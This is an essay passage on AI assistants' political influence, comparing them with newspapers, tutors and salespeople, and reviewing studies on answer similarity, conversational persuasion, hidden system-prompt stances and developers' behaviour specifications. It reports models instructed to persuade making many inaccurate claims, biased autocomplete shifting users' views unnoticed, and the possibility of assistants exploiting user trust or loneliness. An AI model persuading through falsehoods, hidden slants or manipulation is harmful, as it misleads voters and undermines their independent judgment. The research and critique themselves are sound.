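Switching between AI systems could become more difficult, since an assistant that manages someone's calendar, email and bank account will be harder to replace than one that only answers questions. Regulators could respond by requiring companies to make a user's history and connections easy to transfer, much as phone companies in many countries have to let customers keep their numbers. This would address the lock-in without anyone having to authorise the developer's views.

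Users who distrust every large developer can use open-weight models. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run and retrain them. A model on a user's own machine changes only when she changes it, whereas a developer can update a hosted assistant at any time. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley argues that communities with very different beliefs should each have powerful models of their own. He sees no injustice in the Taliban's lack of influence over ChatGPT, since they can refuse to use it or build something else.

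Building an alternative is harder than Masley suggests. Fine-tuning an open-weight model is fairly cheap, but few people have the skill, and the attempt may fail, as it did when Gab tried to make Arya conservative.

### Whether rival models give the same answers

Arya's failure points to a deeper problem, which is that having many assistants to choose from is of little use if they all answer alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar models' answers are, using 100 open-ended requests based on those of real users, each with many possible good answers. They collected 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models. Software then converted every response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning a complete match.

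The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang's team asked for a description of a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Alibaba models produced the same motto for a social media page about success. The researchers couldn't determine why the responses were so similar, because companies keep their training details private. They suggest that developers may share data sources or train on other models' output.

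These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same question normally are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with randomly paired responses from the whole collection, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they describe this only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. A typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the range that Jiang's team found between models. Much of the apparent agreement may therefore come from answering the same question in a similar style.

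Some convergence remains. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer's team also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Neither study gave people the same task, and many English speakers might choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the effect, but they don't claim that it is unreal. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses, so users can get some variety without switching assistants.

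Metaphors and mottos are also poor evidence about the models' politics. GPT and Grok seldom chose the same candidate in Convovo's study, so a voter who dislikes one assistant's advice can find very different advice elsewhere. On other questions the choice is narrower. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans of both parties often saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, so a conservative who left ChatGPT over one of those questions might find much the same slant in Claude or Gemini.

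She might find more variety by using ordinary search instead of an assistant. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers contained less varied information than its traditional results in every subject they examined, and linked less often to small websites. She could also read a conservative newspaper. As long as she can easily do that, the similarity between assistants limits her choice of assistant, but she can still avoid them.

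Newspapers are similar to each other too. Hundreds print the same Associated Press reports, so readers who switch papers may find the same story under a different headline. People have responded by calling for more varied news, but seldom for newspapers to obtain authorisation. It is also unclear who would owe an explanation if AI assistants shared a slant that no developer had chosen, since each company could retrain its own model but could not remove the slant from the others.

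### People who didn't choose the assistant

The points above apply to people who choose an AI system for themselves. In December 2025, xAI announced that it would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador, with over a million pupils. A pupil whose lessons depend on Grok can't switch to Gemini if she dislikes Grok's account of her country's history. She is part of a captive audience, and whoever chose Grok for her has to show that they had the right to.

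That demand falls first on the government that assigned the assistant. It can answer as the Texas board does for textbooks, if it is accountable to voters and lets parents see what their children will use. But an assistant, unlike a textbook, may change after officials approve it. Grok's answers to a liberal user about abortion, for example, changed sharply between February and July 2026, so a school authority's approval in February would not have covered the answers pupils received in July. The authority could require the developer by contract to get its consent before changing the model, or it could choose an open-weight model and keep the same version. Without either safeguard, the developer would be deciding what pupils learn, and the government's original choice of its product would not be enough to justify that.

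The same applies to a welfare office that answers claimants' questions only through an assistant, since claimants can't go to a rival office. Keeping a human adviser available would restore their choice. Employees face a milder form of this problem. Pew's survey found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, but it doesn't show how many have to. Someone whose employer requires Copilot for spreadsheets has little choice at work, but using it for spreadsheets seldom affects what she believes, and she can use another assistant at home when deciding how to vote.

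People who never use assistants can still be affected by them. In October 2026, 8% of American adults were asking chatbots about the election, and the other 92% also live under the representatives whom those 8% helped to choose. They may also read posts and articles that other people wrote with an assistant's help, and writing with a biased model can change what people say. Masley accepts that outsiders would deserve a say if AI came to determine nearly everything that happens on Earth. He doesn't think chatbots do this now, and the evidence on voting so far supports him.

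Avoiding an AI assistant doesn't stop it from influencing other people's votes, and the same is true of a newspaper. But The Sun's opponents in 1997 could at least buy the paper, read what it had printed and publish a reply, while a non-user can't see her neighbour's conversations with ChatGPT.

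## One-to-one conversation compared with broadcasting

The privacy of a neighbour's conversations with ChatGPT would matter less if conversation were no more persuasive than a leaflet. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that compared the two, with almost 77,000 British adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. Others read a 200-word message that a model had written for the same purpose, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

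Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than messages the model wrote, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. The messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. The most effective of the eight sets of instructions the researchers tried told the model to provide facts and evidence. This was 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction.

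More facts also came with more errors. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This may be because a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of accurate ones. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, since one model that the researchers told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

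A second team, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, so they were not mistaking it for a neutral adviser. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) attributes both teams' results more to the accumulation of factual claims than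 to psychological manipulation.

Lin and colleagues say their effects are larger than those usually found for video advertisements, but that comparison relies on other people's studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a direct comparison on three policy issues. Some participants talked to a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while others watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the video. Conversation may therefore persuade people more than a page of text does, but no more than a good short video.

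### Whether personal information helps

Many critics worry that an AI system will use what it knows about people to persuade them. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* partly supports this worry. In its experiments, messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological traits could influence their attitudes. The benefit of personalisation looks small in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method they tried increased it by more than one point.

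Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find something very different. In their experiment, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, each against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, including education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would agree more with its side after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans. The researchers concluded that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive.

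The evidence for that conclusion turned out to be weaker than first reported. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated the comparison between GPT-4 with personal details and GPT-4 without them. The details raised the odds by 49%, but the result was not statistically significant, with an uncertainty range from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The paper now says that it can't establish an advantage from personalisation.

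The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 81% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with a human, so it combines the effect of personalisation with any advantage GPT-4 has without it. With about 150 debates of each kind, the experiment was also too small to measure an effect as slight as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. A real difference may remain, because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A model that has room for only a few facts may gain more from choosing the right ones, though neither study tested this.

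Both studies varied what information the model had about participants beforehand. Even without any, a model can respond to what a participant types. The experiments don't show how much that matters, but it could be part of why conversation works better than a fixed message.

### Debaters and canvassers

Human persuaders can also respond to a listener. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. The models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in typed conversations, without those people being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

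| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are measured against those in people who had chatted about something non-political. The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

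The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length. It normally answered in under a second, with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, its lead fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come much more from the amount of information it can supply than from any special insight into the person it is talking to.

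Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The canvassers in this study worked for a fundraising firm and typed to strangers, whereas canvassers usually meet voters in person. Evidence from doorstep canvassing is mixed. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that contact from campaigns has, on average, no effect on how Americans vote in general elections. They have also studied deep canvassing, in which canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that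 these experiments show deep canvassing can durably change entrenched attitudes. Models did worse when told to use deep canvassing than when told simply to be persuasive, perhaps because a story about losing a job means more from someone who has lost one.

Canvassers also meet people who close the door, whereas participants in the AI experiments were paid to take part. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that this gave the models "a degree of captive attention". Someone who asks ChatGPT about a candidate while cooking dinner may read two sentences and stop. Her assistant also has no instruction to persuade her, unless someone has secretly given it one. Potter and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary use because its models had no such instruction, and it found only a small shift. The larger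 shifts produced by models told to persuade are better evidence of what a developer or a campaign could do than of what assistants do now.

### What a listener gains from conversation

Philosophers have traditionally been more suspicious of broadcasting than of conversation. *The Many-to-Many Model* (Lewiński and Dutilh Novaes, 2025) traces this attitude to Plato, who trusted Socratic dialogue more than long speeches to a passive audience. A listener who can interrupt may expose a bad argument, which the speaker then has to repair, but readers can't get answers to their questions from a written text.

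By this standard, an assistant should be easier to excuse than a newspaper. A tenant who reads The Sun's endorsement of Labour sees the same words as every other reader, and she can't ask the editor how the party's housing policy would affect her rent. With ChatGPT, she can choose the subject, ask about her own circumstances, object to the answer, and demand its evidence and the best Conservative reply. Being able to ask questions should make it easier for her to judge the reasons she is given, as Dworkin's and Scanlon's excuses require.

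But people have to know when to ask. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A user who receives 300 words within a second of every objection has little time to check them, and if she asks for evidence, it comes from the same source.

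This weakens the defence of conversation, but the remedies are familiar. A developer could make its assistant link each claim to a source the user can open, and regulators could fine companies whose products often mislead people. Shorter answers might also help. None of these measures depends on who has the right to run the assistant.

### True reasons that mislead

Mitchell and Douglas, whose definition of rational persuasion appeared earlier, argue that rational persuasion can itself be wrongful, and that online platforms make this wrong more likely. On their view, people may have a complaint against a model that persuades them with facts, even if the facts are true.

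El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give an example of how good reasons can lead to harm. Someone might persuade a person to feed a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The reasons are sound but the information is incomplete, and nobody is at fault. That changes if the persuader knows about the allergy and keeps quiet. An assistant that gave a voter 25 accurate facts in favour of one party's tax plan, but left out the independent estimate of its cost, would similarly mislead her using only genuine reasons.

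McKenna's biased historian does the same thing, so the wrong is not limited to conversation, but conversation can make it easier to commit. A historian has to select facts for all readers at once, and some of them will know what is missing. A persuader who talks to one person can learn what she already knows and leave out only what she won't notice is missing.

A further difficulty is that models can also persuade people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues had models try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, and in the second of two experiments this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. Getting people to agree to small steps before larger ones worked better, as did helping them plan how they would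 act. How much participants felt they had learned didn't predict whether a strategy would get them to sign.

Salespeople use such techniques, which fit Dworkin's idea of persuasion through assessable reasons less well than evidence does. But the techniques are not always manipulative. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so much of it may have come from helping people act on views they already held, as a friend does by offering a lift to the polling station. The complaint is stronger when a model gets someone to sign a petition that she would reject on reflection, and the experiments don't establish how often that happened.

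### Fitting the argument to the person

El-Sayed and colleagues think generative AI creates new risks of manipulation because it can adjust its approach as the user responds, influence people over many conversations in steps too small to notice, and hold more conversations than people can review.

Adjusting an argument to a listener is acceptable in itself. A doctor who learns that a patient is afraid of needles will explain a vaccination differently, and most patients would welcome that. Adjusting becomes a problem when the persuader uses the fear to get something the patient would refuse if she were calm. Aylsworth's test for advertising applies here too. If a developer used what a user had revealed about her loneliness to keep her subscribed, it would pass the test only if she approved of that, and few users would.

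Trust makes such misuse more serious. Hackenburg and colleagues report a separate experiment in which an AI and professional canvassers asked people for charitable donations. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. People who use an assistant every day for recipes and job applications are also less wary of it than shoppers are of a car salesman, and they may bring that trust to a conversation about politics.

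People are much less welcoming of an AI system when they know in advance that it is meant to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons about campaigns that might contact them on an issue they considered important. Participants found it less acceptable for a campaign to try to persuade them than to inform them, and less acceptable to use a chatbot than a human. They also saw both persuasion and chatbots as greater threats to their freedom to form their own opinions. This suggests that an assistant with a hidden aim would benefit from trust that its users would withdraw if they knew about the aim. That is a reason to require disclosure, and to hold an assistant to the loyalty that Grimmelmann expects of an adviser. A company that met both duties would answer the complaint about trust without showing that it had a mandate.

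### Persuasion in one direction

In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, the philosopher Paolo Monti (2026) objects that a chatbot can't take part in a conversation as an equal. Monti draws on Jürgen Habermas, who holds that people reach valid agreement on norms only in a real dialogue whose participants try to understand each other and are open to each other's reasons. A chatbot may convince a user that eating meat is wrong, but she can't convince it of anything in return, even if it writes that she has changed its mind. It also can't question its developer's rules. If the developer has banned certain words, for example, the chatbot can't argue against the ban or lift it.

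Monti can accept that current models often revise an answer when a user objects, because the revision usually affects only that conversation. A teacher whom a pupil convinces that a textbook is unfair may teach the subject differently next year. An assistant will normally give the next user the same answer it first gave, because the earlier user's argument hasn't reached anyone who can act on it.

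But the same complaint applies to every broadcaster. Talking to a newspaper or a television advertisement doesn't change the views of the people who produced it. Monti's argument therefore shows that a conversation with an assistant falls short of dialogue between equals, but not that it is worse than a broadcast. The argument does undermine part of the case for conversation. Plato trusted dialogue because both sides could correct each other, and in a conversation with an assistant only the user's beliefs are really open to change.

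Broadcasters also have some people who can listen. A reader can write to the editor, and other readers may see the letter. The equivalent for an assistant would let users challenge its rules before people with the power to change them, and see the reply. Monti considers a more modest reform, in which chatbots explain their statements, for instance by identifying the most relevant training sources. He thinks this would bring the exchange closer to reasoned dialogue but not make it reciprocal.

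### Speech that nobody else can answer

Public speech lets opponents know what they have to answer. Baldwin could reply to the Daily Mail's insult because it was in print, and Fred Cook could demand airtime because a radio station had broadcast an attack on him. If an assistant told 10,000 voters something misleading about a candidate in separate conversations, she might never find out. Even if one voter sent her a screenshot, she wouldn't know how many others had received the same answer or how to reach them.

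Critics of existing media have noticed similar problems. In *Counterspeech*, Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) observe that some harmful speech takes place in spaces that other speakers can hardly enter. They add that counterspeech can prepare an audience for claims it will hear later. A candidate, for example, could ask several assistants about herself, find the common errors and publish corrections. Voters might then recognise the errors, and assistants that search the web might find the corrections.

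This works best for answers that stay much the same from one user to another. The paper *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that conversational systems tailor their explanations to information about the user, which makes their omissions harder to inspect than the order of search results. Outsiders can still sample conversations, as the Princeton researchers did with ChatGPT, but prepared questions may miss what an assistant writes after an hour of conversation about someone's job and family.

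Mill's condition about rivals is partly met here, because the voter who consults ChatGPT also watches television, reads newspapers and talks to friends. A rival can reach her with a different view of the candidate but can't answer the particular argument ChatGPT gave her.

### Tutors, confessors and salespeople

Private persuasion is older than print. A tutor teaches one pupil with nobody else in the room. Church law forbids a Catholic priest to reveal what he hears in confession. A door-to-door salesman learns what a householder fears and adjusts his pitch. All three adapt to the listener, and people trust the tutor and the priest a good deal, yet hardly anyone asks any of the three for a public mandate.

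Tutors, confessors and salesmen each have an excuse for acting without authorisation. The pupil's parents chose the tutor and can replace him. The believer can leave the church, and she knows the doctrine her confessor represents because the church publishes it. The salesman's interest is obvious, and when that isn't enough protection, the law can give customers time to think. In the European Union, for instance, people who sign a contract on the doorstep usually have 14 days to cancel it. Someone who objects to an AI assistant merely because it speaks in private, adapts to the listener or invites trust would have to explain why tutors, confessors and salesmen should not also be authorised.

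These persuaders are also numerous and largely independent. Suppose instead that one company employed every tutor in the country and gave them all the same notes on history. Each lesson would still be private, and no tutor would be doing anything new, but the tutors' biases would no longer offset each other. A pupil who changed tutors would hear the same account and might mistake the agreement for confirmation.

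The bias would also be hard to see. If one owner controlled every newspaper, anyone could buy the papers and notice that they all took the same side. Most of what independent tutors teach goes unseen, but no single tutor reaches many pupils. The company would reach as many people as the newspaper owner, through lessons as private as a tutor's, and only the company could know what pupils across the country were hearing. The Catholic Church, with priests who hear confession around the world, comes closer to this than most institutions, but its doctrine is public and priests still differ in how they apply it.

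Each large AI developer is in the tutoring company's position towards its own users, although no developer conducts all the conversations and many people use more than one assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a developer could gain power over political contests even if every campaign had equal access to its model, because it could decide which positions the model argues for. If the model presented a party's case badly, the party would lose votes in conversations it couldn't hear.

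Some of this advantage would disappear if outsiders could see more. Regulators could require developers to let independent researchers test their assistants at scale, and users could volunteer their conversations for study, with their names removed. If researchers could then reliably describe what an assistant tells different voters, its developer would be more like the owner of a very large newspaper, whose opponents at least know what they have to answer. If the answers varied too much with each user's history for outsiders to describe, the developer would have a kind of knowledge and influence that neither newspapers nor tutors have had, and its critics would have better grounds for asking what gives it the right to them.

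## Declared editorial stances and undeclared model dispositions

A voter who read The Sun's endorsement of Labour in 2024 knew which side the paper was on. She could discount its praise of Labour's housing policy, buy a different paper, or blame the editor later if the advice turned out badly. An AI assistant may have a disposition (a stable tendency in how it answers) that favours Labour just as much, but users who haven't been told about it can't respond in these ways.

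### How readers treat a known slant

Readers seem to discount what they expect a newspaper to say. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) found that an endorsement in an American presidential election moved readers more when it went against the paper's usual leaning.

In their working paper, Knight and Chiang (2008) used a national survey that questioned hundreds of people each day in the run-up to the 2000 and 2004 elections and asked which newspaper they read most. The economists could therefore compare readers who answered before their newspaper published its endorsement with those who answered after. The sample had 32,014 people, about 12% of whom answered after the endorsement.

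The economists measured each paper's leaning as its probability of endorsing the Democrat, which they estimated from its ownership and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. For 2000, the probability was 90% for The New York Times, 54% for The Washington Post and 17% for The Dallas Morning News. The New York Times then endorsed Al Gore and The Dallas Morning News endorsed George W. Bush, and each persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch. The Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times made more surprising choices and persuaded about 3%.

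A liberal paper may have few readers left to persuade, which could produce the same pattern without any discounting. But Knight and Chiang found a stronger effect among moderate readers, who were still open to persuasion. However, the result was only marginally significant once they allowed for separate trends among each paper's readers, and it was not significant when they estimated a paper's leaning from the politics of its local market instead of its own readers.

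### Why a known slant carries less weight

Suppose a voter thinks the Democrat and the Republican are equally likely to be the better candidate. A left-leaning newspaper has investigated both. It endorses the Democrat 95% of the time when the Democrat is better, and 80% of the time when the Republican is better. If the paper endorses the Democrat, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the Democrat really is better:

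(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The voter has learned little, because the paper would probably have endorsed the Democrat anyway. She would learn much more from an endorsement of the Republican. The paper endorses the Republican 20% of the time when the Republican is better and only 5% of the time when the Democrat is, so the probability that the Republican is better would rise to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%.

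The next table shows what happens if she is wrong or unsure about the paper's leaning. It assumes a neutral paper picks the better candidate 75% of the time and a right-leaning paper is the mirror image of the left-leaning one. Each percentage is the probability she gives to the Democrat being better. The last column averages these probabilities, weighted by how often the paper actually endorses each side (the Democrat 87.5% of the time).

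| What she believes about the paper | After it endorses the Democrat | After it endorses the Republican | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leans left, which is true | 54.3% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| It is neutral | 75.0% | 25.0% | 68.8% |
| It leans one way, but she doesn't know which | 57.5% | 42.5% | 55.6% |
| It leans right | 80.0% | 45.7% | 75.7% |

If she knows the slant, her average belief stays at 50%, where it started. Individual endorsements still inform her, but the slant doesn't systematically help the Democrat. Knight and Chiang derive the same result from their own model. If she thinks the paper is neutral, the slant adds almost 19 points to the Democrat's average. A vague suspicion of bias removes most of that gain, but it also makes her ignore much of the information in a surprising endorsement. A false label is the worst case, because it makes her mistake the paper's routine endorsements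 for surprising ones.

Real readers don't calculate like this, and an assistant usually gives arguments as well as a verdict. A voter can partly judge an argument on its merits, whatever its source. But she can't check every fact an assistant includes or leaves out, so she has to judge that selection by what she knows about the source.

### Hidden, unknown and unfulfilled

Users may not know an assistant's slant because someone hides it, because the developer doesn't know about it either, or because the model doesn't behave as the developer promised.

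A stance is easiest to hide in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, turn off Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics. The document's example is a service offering one-sided material for debate practice, where users know the material is one-sided. Operators may also give Claude a different name and keep their instructions confidential. Claude should acknowledge that confidential instructions exist if a user asks, and operators may not use deceptive tactics that could harm users. But a user who never asks could discuss an election with a Claude-based assistant called "Aria from TechCorp" without learning that it has instructions.

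A slant the developer doesn't know about is harder to deal with because nobody can declare it. Researchers found that ChatGPT rarely recommended Hungary's Tisza party, and they saw no sign that anyone had planned this. Ignorance is a reasonable excuse at first, but it is weaker if the developer could easily have tested for the slant, and it no longer holds once someone publishes the results. A company that knows its assistant overlooks a party, but doesn't tell users, is hiding the slant even though it didn't create it.

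Gab's chatbot Arya often leaned left despite its conservative label. A conservative who trusts the label is like a voter who thinks a left-leaning newspaper leans right. She may give a liberal argument extra weight because it seems to come from her own side.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI and Anthropic don't declare a political stance. Their behaviour documents, which set out how their models should act, promise to avoid having one.

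OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version organises its guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

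The Spec keeps objectivity as a firm default on political questions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and businesses can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. The Princeton researchers found that memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party, which may be the kind of drift this rule forbids.

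Anthropic asks Claude to behave more like a professional who deals with the public. By default, Claude should discuss the arguments about abortion but keep any opinion to itself. It should also use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Accuracy still comes first on politically sensitive facts, so the constitution doesn't require Claude to give false claims equal time.

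Both companies also promise not to steer users. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also says it intends to train for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The word "intentionally" limits the first promise to deliberate hidden stances, so a slant that OpenAI doesn't know about wouldn't break it.

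Anthropic's standard concerns the methods Claude uses to change people's minds. It permits evidence, sound arguments and accurate appeals to emotion, but not exploiting psychological weaknesses. According to the constitution, Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was trying to influence them, or if they would be upset to find out. This is close to Aylsworth's test for advertising, which is whether people would accept the process that produced their desire.

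The documents differ more on influence over many people at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, which is mainly a rule against misuse. Anthropic also worries about ordinary conversations. Its constitution warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason well and to avoid making their views more alike.

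In that passage, Anthropic concedes something to critics who reject the parity argument by treating Claude's influence as unlike an individual's. But it responds by telling Claude to be careful. In Lazar's terms, this addresses how the company uses its power and leaves open why the company should hold it.

Both documents promise even-handedness, so they don't help users discount a model's political lean. A user who believes the promise is like the voter who thinks the paper is neutral, and if the model does lean, the document could increase its influence. The promises also don't help users choose between ChatGPT and Claude on political grounds. They are more useful for assigning blame. OpenAI says a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and a user who gets a one-sided answer about the death penalty can say that ChatGPT has broken a published rule.

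British broadcasters promise impartiality instead of declaring a side, and viewers have some reason to believe them because Ofcom can investigate and fine them. A developer's promise of neutrality also needs someone outside the company to check it.

### Why a document can't guarantee conduct

A newspaper makes an endorsement by publishing it, so the declaration and the conduct are the same act. A behaviour document only describes what the developer wants a model to do, and the developer must then train the model to do it. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that this training doesn't always succeed, and OpenAI repeated the warning about its latest version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

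OpenAI gives four reasons for the gap. The company may update the document before training a model on the changes, since it usually writes rules up to three months ahead. Training can accidentally teach something the document forbids, for example if the people who rate answers all prefer compassionate ones. No training can cover every situation users bring up. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. It might learn to present both sides whenever a question mentions the death penalty, for example, and then give only one side when a user asks how the law should punish murderers.

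The documents are also incomplete. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. The 2025 version said that the public text might omit some details, but that nothing in it conflicted with the company's intentions. Anthropic trains its models with some narrower guidelines that it doesn't publish widely. It expects most of these to be mundane and says they should never conflict with the constitution, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the guidelines.

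Published evaluations can measure the gap between a developer's stated rules and its models' behavior. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. The company says its newer models follow the Spec more closely, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

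This kind of test can show that a model breaks a rule, but it isn't well suited to finding a slant, which is often a pattern across hundreds of answers that each look acceptable alone. A model might always mention both parties' tax plans but describe the costs of only one. To find this, testers need to ask matched questions, such as requests for the best case for abolishing the death penalty and the best case for keeping it, and compare the quality of the answers.

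Outside audits, like those by the Washington Post and Princeton, report which way an assistant leans and by how much, which the behaviour documents do not. A user who reads one can allow for the assistant's lean much as she allows for a newspaper's. But she can rely on a newspaper's reputation for years, while an audit describes one version of a model on certain questions. Grok's answers about abortion shifted between February and July 2026, so a label from February would have been misleading by the summer. Developers would therefore have to repeat the tests whenever they changed a model substantially, and report the results by subject.

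### Whether telling people helps

Disclosure is a good remedy only if people can use it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI assistant suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased its suggestions towards one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

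A survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a news aggregator's summary, reports a change of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and says it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

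One reason may be that the assistant influenced what people wrote. Its suggestions had a stronger effect than the same suggestions presented as fixed text, so part of the influence came from participants working the biased views into their own writing. It is harder for a reader to discount a sentence she has just written than an editor's argument about the death penalty.

Other warnings have worked better, such as the banners on biased search rankings and the warning in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that a chatbot was biased against the user's party. Both gave the direction of the bias. Particle.news says the warnings about the writing assistant concerned possible bias or misinformation. If they didn't say which way the assistant leaned, participants couldn't have corrected for it properly, like the voter who knows only that a paper has some slant.

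This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments also differed in task, topic and kind of AI system. Recognising a chatbot's bias hardly protected people in Fisher's experiment, so knowing the direction of the bias may not be enough. Disclosure also has a drawback, since the warning that a chatbot was biased against people's party made them less willing to give up common misconceptions. Labelling an assistant "left-leaning" might lead conservatives to distrust its accurate answers about vaccines or voting deadlines. A label for each subject, based on measured results, would do less of this damage than a single label for the whole assistant.

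### What newspapers hide

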